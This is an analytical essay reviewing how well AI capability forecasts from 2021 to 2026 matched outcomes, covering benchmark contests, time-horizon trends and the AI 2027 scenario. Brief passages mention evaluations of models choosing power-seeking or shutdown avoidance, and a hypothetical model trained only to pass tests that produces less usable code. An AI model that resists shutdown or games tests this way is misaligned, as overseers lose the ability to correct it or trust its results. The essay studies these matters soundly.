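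Jones and colleagues tried this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all their settings. A forecast that is too low gives developers a false sense of security. Theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

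They also gave a model thousands of different roles, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Answers to such questions may not match what a model would do in a real job.

The method cannot predict an ability that a model lacks. If every request in the test has a probability of zero, or one too small to measure, there is no line to fit. Jones and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. For some substances, fewer than ten requests had produced any useful answer after 100 tries each, so they had to increase the number of tries to 500. The method also extrapolates to more requests for the same model, whereas forecasting capabilities requires predictions about the next model. And it assumes that future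 requests will resemble those in the test, so it leaves out whatever users discover by trying something new.

The researchers must also name the behaviour in advance so that they can recognise it. Later methods share this limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for rare behaviour in stages. The researchers might keep the most extreme tenth of a model's responses, generate more prompts like the ones that produced them, and keep the most extreme tenth again. If 30% of the responses at the last stage exceed the danger threshold, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. This can take as few as 200 tests. But the researchers must first choose a score that defines "extreme". In their experiments, they used the response's length or how much it repeated itself.

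*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closer to predicting an ability before it exists. In small models, it forecasts when a particular ability will appear by detecting an internal change known to come before it. The ability appeared after about 1.19 times as much training as the change, so a change at step 10,000 would put the ability at about step 11,900. This ratio held over 80 training runs, and the method gave no false alarms in 33 runs designed to produce them. Nobody has shown that the method works for frontier models, and the researchers had to know both the ability and its warning sign in advance.

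### The near-term defence, tested on 2023 to 2026

Erdil's objection is weaker against forecasts of only a year or two, because most abilities that appear in that time develop from skills researchers already measure. His examples don't refute this, since they mostly concern how the lists looked seven to ten years later, and he warns only against extrapolating beyond "a few years".

In hindsight, however, nearly any ability can be described as an extension of an older one, just as nearly any use of AI can be described as prediction. A stricter test is whether researchers were already measuring the ability itself a year or two before AI became good at it.

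| Ability | Early result | Later result | Measured in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems | 1.96% on SWE-bench, October 2023 | 80.9% on its human-checked subset, November 2025 | Yes |
| Operating a desktop computer | 12.24% on OSWorld, April 2024 | 72.5%, February 2026 | Yes |
| Solving disguised planning puzzles | Under 5%, July 2024 | 52.8%, September 2024 | Yes, but with no trend to extend |
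| Original research in mathematics | None by August 2025, in Dickens's account | Old conjectures answered weekly, August 2026 | Only through problems with known answers |

Software and computer use support the reply. Both had low but measurable scores almost two years before models became good at them, so a forecaster could have listed them and debated only how fast they would improve. The planning puzzles were also on the list, but a forecaster could not have predicted the later results from their scores.

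Mathematical research is the hardest case for defending extrapolation from observed skills. A forecaster in 2025 who had listed "mathematics" would have been right that it would improve, but rising scores on problems with known answers didn't show when AI would start to solve open ones. According to Dickens, the change took a year, which is well within the range of a near-term forecast. Whether this counts as an ability missing from the list depends on how finely the forecaster divided up the skills.

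These four cases probably make the method look better than it is, because abilities with a benchmark are the easiest to find in hindsight. But reasoning models arrived in the middle of the period, so it was not easy to forecast. The defence seems right about which kinds of ability appear within two years, but much less reliable about when they appear. Ho and colleagues projected a single capability score three years ahead, which avoids naming skills, but the score can reflect a new ability only after someone has built a test for it.

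Forecasts from these years could also be too cautious. In their 2023 essay, Frey and Osborne wrote that language models might already be close to their upper limit, and that without major breakthroughs, larger versions would do little to widen the range of work that AI could automate. They expected such models to compete with average human talent, not with the best. AI has since settled mathematical questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer. But the forecast applied only if there were no major breakthroughs, and its defenders can argue that reasoning models were one.

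In the same essay, Frey and Osborne observed that AI does best when people know exactly what to optimise for, and that false statements are easier to fix when a program can check whether they are true. These observations were a better guide to what was coming than their list of skills. If they had applied them to the list, they might have put mathematics and programming at the top.

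## How past forecasts of this kind turned out

Frey and Osborne's 2023 remarks included no numbers, so readers can argue about whether they were right. Since 2021, several groups have collected AI forecasts with numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show how accurate the forecasts were.

### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

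On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the June 2022 question closed, three years earlier than the forecasters expected a score that high. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of robustness to images altered to fool the model.

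Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which explains part of the miss. Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts, thought that without this limit his 90% range might have included the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the width of the distribution. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then.

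This was a rate error, but the forecasters had almost no trend to extend, because so few models had attempted MATH. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had risen. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He listed the likely sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. The MATH score reached 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and GPT-4's 86% on MMLU was at the 66th percentile. Most of the improvements he listed for MATH happened, but he admits in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data as well.

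Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. At one point the median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that simply combining two published advances would give 74.2%. He ranked his own forecasts about level with those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and put Hypermind's last. He pointed out that two questions are very few to judge anyone by.

### Superforecasters against experts

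Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants to compare specialists with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects from AI to renewable energy. Across those 38, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

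The specialists predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. According to the Longterm Wiki, the specialists had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Both figures are low, and the superforecasters in particular had expected slower progress.

In an example from Steinhardt, the superforecasters in the tournament's first round put their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 at 55%. Minerva had already reached 50.3%, and the score passed 69% a year before the question was due to close. The superforecasters had missed Minerva's result and raised their forecasts in the final round. The specialists may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time, which would be an advantage in information more than judgment.

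### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year's progress, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results.

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, and on FrontierMath. They were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Among forecasters who explained their Cybench forecasts, some had judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

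The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate, but earlier and later forecasts erred in opposite directions. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI then announced o3, which scored about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among those made before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those made after it.

The largest error was in the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for which the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

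Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many were right, as far as anyone knows, that models would not devise truly new threats, but wrong to doubt that models could give much help to people with only basic training. But forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

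### An expert panel and its time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

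The experts' answer implies a doubling time of about seven months, the rate METR first published in 2025. At the 131-day doubling time METR published in January 2026, 1.5 hours would have grown to nearly 6. The actual result will probably be higher still. In November, METR put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week, and 80% horizons have tended to be a quarter to a sixth as long, which suggests 7 to 10 hours. AI would then reach an 80% horizon of eight hours earlier than the panel forecast. The median expert expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

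In August and September 2025, an earlier LEAP survey asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to, as LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports. These are famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026.

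Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the fact that this one happened doesn't by itself make the forecast bad. The timing counts against it more. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they would have given the event about a 5% chance of happening in the first 14 months, and they presumably put more of the 20% on the later years.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

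On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time with about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

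Within two months, METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She was impressed that the model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

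METR's November measurement, by Kinniment and colleagues, falls between her two forecasts. A working week is about 40 hours, which matches her 80th percentile from January and is well under half of her March figure. But the year has a few weeks left, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that could finish week-long tasks, came out in September. If its time horizon was 40 hours and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach about 70 hours by the end of December.

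It will be hard to tell which forecast was closer. ErnestScribbler calculated that errors in the human timings could make any single horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. January's forecast would be too high if the true figure were 17 hours, and March's would be nearly right if it were 92.

Cotra also made ten forecasts in words, including one that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That summer, after AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, she decided that this forecast had clearly failed. When she scored it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found it more ambiguous than she had assumed.

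### Too fast, then too slow

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research overestimated how fast AI would improve, whereas most forecasters underestimated it. He thought AI could plausibly reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short.

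In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, but he thought this might reflect a one-time jump when o3 arrived, so he expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years.

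This time progress was faster than Greenblatt expected. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks, and if that doubled every 170 days, it would reach about 18 hours in September 2026, less than half of a working week. Greenblatt had changed his mind well before then. He writes in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly above his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again even after he had raised them.

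### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. Its authors included many numerical predictions so that they could check them later. The scenario was not everyone's central forecast. Co-author Lifland's median for superhuman coding was 2030, while the project's model gave December 2028.

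AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that pace, a measure predicted to rise by 10 points would rise by 6.5. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

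The pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories gives 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The authors prefer categories because nearly half of the individual predictions are about computing power. For time horizons, the pace also depends on which prediction is used. The authors had shared a graph with an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and tdko pointed out that GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. They later found an error in the graph. Horizons grew at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of their original model.

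By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which they had done badly. Of the scenario's predictions for 2026, they judged the early section, on coding automation, very accurate and the middle section more of a miss. The middle section predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects, which apparently hadn't happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would secure itself against criminal gangs and rogue insiders, and they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had done so. They erred most in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

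In November the authors reported that AI was speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They based this on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which depends on evidence that Anthropic has redacted. But a central run of their original model put the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026, many times longer than METR's November measurement implies.

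The AI Futures Project moved its dates for advanced AI later during 2025 and then earlier in April 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They say an Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November all its authors thought an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given an even chance of its arriving before 2029.

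### The forecasts together

For the AI Digest survey, the "Range" column gives the share of forecasters' own 80% ranges that contained the result.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Forecast | Range | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | Result far in upper tail | 50.3% | Rate, too slow |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | Result far in upper tail | About 68% | Rate, too slow |
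| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | Distribution | Result at 41st percentile | 69.6% | Small |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | Distribution | Result at 66th percentile | 86% | Small |
| Tournament superforecasters, first round, 2022 | MATH, 2024 | Distribution | 95th percentile 55% | 69.6% by June 2023 | Rate, too slow |
| AI Digest, start of 2025 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 87% | 1.13 | Small |
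| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | Rate, too fast |
| AI Digest | Cybench | 62% | 70% | 82% | Rate, too slow |
| AI Digest | OSWorld | 60% | 86% | 72.6% | Rate, too slow |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath | 40% | 77% | 40.7% | Small |
| AI Digest | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | 58% | $30.4 billion | Rate, too slow |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | None | 74.5% | Rate, too fast |
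| Greenblatt, early 2025 | 50% horizon, August 2025 | 8 hours "plausible" | None | 2.3 hours | Rate, too fast |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Doubling time, next two years | 170 days | None | About 110 days so far | Rate, too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 15–40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) | About 40 hours in November | Rate, too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | None | About 40 hours in November | Rate, probably too fast |
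| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Not reported | Probably 7–10 hours in November | Rate, too slow |

Every sizeable error in the table is a rate error, but this is weak evidence of how common list errors are, because a contest can only test forecasts about abilities its organisers thought of. The 2021 contest had no question about whether AI would run a computer or repair a software project, so it could not have recorded its forecasters' failure to expect either.

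### Extending the trend or adjusting it

Extending the recent trend in time horizons would have been more accurate than most of the forecasters' adjustments. Applying the 135-day doubling time that Greenblatt had measured to GPT-5's 214 minutes gives about 28 hours for September 2026, which is still too low but closer than the 18 hours from his adjusted rate. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not begun by November.

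The forecasters who relied on the long-run trend did worse. Cotra started from a doubling time of a little over six months and adjusted it in the right direction, but not far enough. METR published its 131-day estimate two weeks after her forecast. The LEAP experts had that estimate but still gave answers matching the older, slower rate. So the advice to "just extend the trend" doesn't specify how far back the trend should start, which was the choice that mattered most in 2026.

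Adjusting the trend helped when the forecaster could name specific reasons for it. Steinhardt did well in 2022 by adding up specific improvements, some of which researchers had already published, whereas the Cybench forecasters only felt that the tasks were hard. Even a careful extrapolation can overshoot when scores are near the top of a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the curves fitted by Pimpale and colleagues were about six points too high, almost as far off as the AI Digest median.

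Many of the worst adjustments were reactions to a single new model. Forecasters expected too much on FrontierMath after o3, and Greenblatt expected too little after GPT-5. Cotra's March forecast may be another case. Her new figure was close to what a fast trend would give, since starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months leads to just under 100 hours by the end of December. But the low end of METR's interval for that model was 5.3 hours, and starting from there gives only 42. Averaging over several recent models reduces the effect of such noise, but it also makes a forecaster slower to notice a real change.

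### Which way the errors lean

Most of the large errors were underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reached the same conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have forecast well by expecting events the leaders promised in six months to happen in six to 18 months. His own projections from March 2025, which he had presented as a continuation of the trend, also underestimated progress.

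Past forecasts did tend to underestimate progress, but the errors had few independent causes. Minerva alone accounts for the MATH errors in both the 2021 contest and the first round of the tournament, and the rapid progress of coding agents since late 2025 accounts for most of the errors about time horizons. A forecaster who now corrects for past underestimates is assuming another surprise of that size. Forecasts of very fast progress, such as Greenblatt's in early 2025 and AI 2027, mostly overestimated benchmark results.

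### How wide the ranges were

The 2021 and 2022 forecast ranges were much too narrow. On three of the four MATH and MMLU questions of the first two years, the results fell far out in the tails of the Hypermind forecasts, and the website's limit explains only some of that. Steinhardt thinks most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. His own upper limit for the MATH score in 2024 was 97.5%, compared with 95% for the tournament's AI experts, although their medians were almost the same.

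The AI Digest forecasters did better. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of their 80% ranges contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because everyone was forecasting the same five results, and if a result falls near the middle of the forecasts, nearly everyone's range will contain it. For revenue, where the result was nearly double the median forecast, the share fell to 58%. Also, only about four in ten respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

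### Forecasts that people remember

Some of the confidence in AI forecasting comes from famous successes. Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of the years to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the date could mistake the scenario for a slightly garbled history of what happened. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, and the scenario's reputation helped AI 2027 find an audience.

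People remember that scenario because it turned out well. Suppose 200 people publish scenarios, and each has a 2% chance of matching events closely through luck alone. About four will seem prescient, and readers will have forgotten the other 196. Kokotajlo's success is still evidence of skill, since detailed scenarios rarely match by luck, but it is weaker evidence than if someone had picked him out in advance. The same caution applies to Cotra, Greenblatt and AI 2027. These forecasters published their forecasts and then graded themselves, misses included. Most forecasters never do this, so these ones are probably more careful than average.

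Contests largely avoid this problem because the organisers set the questions in advance and score every answer. A complete public record also helps. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them all a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Judging the forecasters' skill from this 48% success rate would require some measure of how hard the predictions were to get right.

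## Which trends extrapolation covers well and which it covers badly

Most forecasts that came due between 2021 and 2026 were about verifiable tasks, where a person or program can quickly check success, such as coding problems with tests. Very few were about judgment tasks, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing what to research next. The fairly good record of trend extrapolation therefore comes from a narrow sample of the tasks AI might do.

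### Software and mathematics

Extrapolation works best for software and mathematics, because developers can train models on the same kind of feedback that testers use to measure them. In reinforcement learning on a coding problem, the model writes many attempts, a program tests each one without anyone having to read it, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If each check takes a minute of computer time, about 700 machines can check a million attempts in a day. If each attempt needed an hour of an expert's attention, checking a million would keep 500 experts busy for a year.

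This training also tends to advance in small steps. A model learns little from a problem it never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. A batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a success if the model solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, and a 96% chance if it solves it once in 20. Models therefore learn mostly from problems at the edge of their ability, and each gain brings slightly harder problems within reach. As long as developers keep adding computing power and suitable problems, scores should rise fairly steadily.

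The pace can still change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curve shapes on four measures: Epoch's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored its predictions mainly on the next six months, then added more data and repeated the test. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A forecaster who extended the older line in 2024 would have correctly predicted improvement but underestimated its rate.

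WeirdML showed no acceleration, although a program can score its tasks too. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not targeted in their recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change in pace would be hard to detect. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, automatic checking makes rapid progress possible, but developers also have to train for the skill.

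Mathematics fits the pattern better than it first appears to, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof even if nobody knew beforehand that the theorem was true. This probably helps explain why AI has improved at research mathematics, which looks like creative work, about as fast as at coding. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record when Lee reported it, and 166 on the general index. Neither index measures the ability to decide which theorems are worth proving, which is still a matter of judgment.

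Agents also tend to succeed on long projects when progress is easy to verify. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, they completed software projects of this kind that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws, and making code run faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth, and anticipating an adversary.

Some of the regularity comes from how researchers choose their tests. METR wrote in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Benchmarks therefore oversample skills that are about to improve, and once a benchmark exists, AI developers can optimize for it. A forecaster can reasonably extend a benchmark's trend to predict future scores on that benchmark, but applying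 the same rate to everything AI can't do will usually overestimate how quickly AI will improve.

### Similar growth at different levels

In 2025 METR applied the time-horizon method to domains outside its usual software tasks. It found similar exponential growth, but the length of the horizons varied widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. In visual computer use, where the agent works from what is on the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting images.

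When two horizons grow at the same rate, the shorter one trails the longer by a fixed delay. A ratio of 40 between them is 5.3 doublings, and a ratio of 100 is 6.6. At 131 days per doubling, computer use would trail software by about 1.9 to 2.4 years.

A rough check against OSWorld suggests that the estimated lag of about two years is reasonable. OSWorld's desktop tasks take people a median of about two minutes. Claude models completed 14.9% of them in October 2024 and 62.9% in September 2025, so they must have passed 50% between those dates. That was one to two years after the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a software horizon of 3.6 minutes. The real lag was probably a little longer, because software horizons had reached two minutes before that version.

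For a domain with a short record, a forecaster may be able to apply the growth rate of time horizons in software, but not the horizons themselves. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Applying software's growth rate is safest where developers can train on similar feedback, as they can for computer use.

Even some software tasks don't fit the method. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance software jobs with real prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success on it, although price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and models should therefore fail more often on expensive jobs. METR's note does not explain why. On a set of tasks like this, the curve relating length to success would be almost flat, so a small improvement in the model could change its horizon enormously.

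Agents' measured performance depends on how researchers grade the work as well as on how messy the tasks are. When METR graded the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score, agents performed substantially worse. Code can pass every test and still lack documentation or ignore the project's conventions.

The gap between the two kinds of grading can change. Suppose an agent's code passes the tests 60% of the time and a reviewer would accept half of the code that passes, so 30% of its work is usable. Developers then train the next model only to pass the tests. Its code passes 90% of the time, but the reviewer would accept only 40% of what passes, so 36% is usable. The test score has risen by 30 percentage points, while the share of usable work has risen by 6.

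### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the models' designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

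A program can check whether an evaluation runs, but not whether it measures anything important. Philosophical arguments are a little easier to turn into a test, because once people have rated them, a program can compare a model's grades with the human ratings. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, which may be the source of the November task. But the ratings are judgments, so if careful people disagree about an argument, a low score may not show that the model is wrong.

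Models seem to be improving at designing evaluations. METR rates the best models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above" it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use, or perhaps "borderline" covers scores on both sides of it.

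Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows the direction of progress, but it doesn't give forecasters a curve to extend. They can't tell how large that step was or how many more it would take to produce a useful design. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

One reason is the time grading takes. Suppose one model succeeds at 20% of such tasks and its successor at 30%. Testers need about 290 results from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A program could grade these overnight, but experts who need an hour for each result would take 580 hours, about a quarter of all the time people spent attempting METR's original tasks.

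Poor judgment also shows up in longer technical work. In June 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's tests had solved, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

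The successor's results also came mainly from work that is easy to check. In its November 2026 evaluation, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The main evidence was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. A forecaster can use the speedrun results to predict faster speedruns, but those results don't measure the judgment that full automation would also require.

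### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Company records of everyday work avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because nobody designed the tasks to be easy to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. The agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presents the result as a sign that AI development could speed up.

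Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Engineers can automatically test the speed and output of inference code, the software that runs a model after training, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks agents can do. A large company's inference system is also unusual and complicated, and a newcomer would probably struggle with it too.

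We can estimate a growth rate from the March and November figures if we assume that success falls with task length along a METR-style curve, with the slope METR found for GPT-5. Going from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length then means that the 50% horizon became about 3.6 times as long in eight months, which is nearly two doublings. That is one doubling every four months or so, close to the 3.6 months METR reports for its own tasks. A flatter curve would imply faster growth. As with METR's other domains, the horizon is far shorter than on the standard software tasks but seems to grow at a similar rate.

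The estimate assumes that the two-to-four-hour tasks were equally hard in March and November, which is doubtful because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose that in March an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give it nine easy tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 74%. By November it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, but researchers now give it equal numbers of each, so its overall success rate falls to 65% even though it has improved at both kinds of task.

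This probably happened at OpenAI to some extent. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, from September, that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If the tasks also got harder within the two-to-four-hour group, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement.

Selection has the opposite effect on the level of the success rate. Researchers have little reason to delegate a task if they are sure the agent will fail, so 46% is probably higher than the agent's success rate would be across all their two-to-four-hour tasks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that work may never appear in the delegation data.

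The September post also says that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours, since an agent that can finish some well-defined multi-day tasks may still fail at many shorter ones that are vague or depend on unfamiliar code. A forecaster who wants to know how much research agents will take over should use the success rate, because a claim that an agent can do a task doesn't include how often it succeeds.

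### Naam's gap of more than thirty times

Ramez Naam uses this kind of internal data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. For the same models, benchmark-based 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and he puts the ratios for the original AI 2027 scenario at 111 and 114. He blames the choice of tasks, because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and this excludes much of the messiness of real work, even in computer science.

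He has responded to three objections: that Epoch AI's index might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the delegated tasks might have been impossible.

The objection about Anthropic applies mainly to Naam's larger ratios, such as the 133 he gets by comparing OpenAI's internal horizon with the best models of September. Another company's lead can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares the same models.

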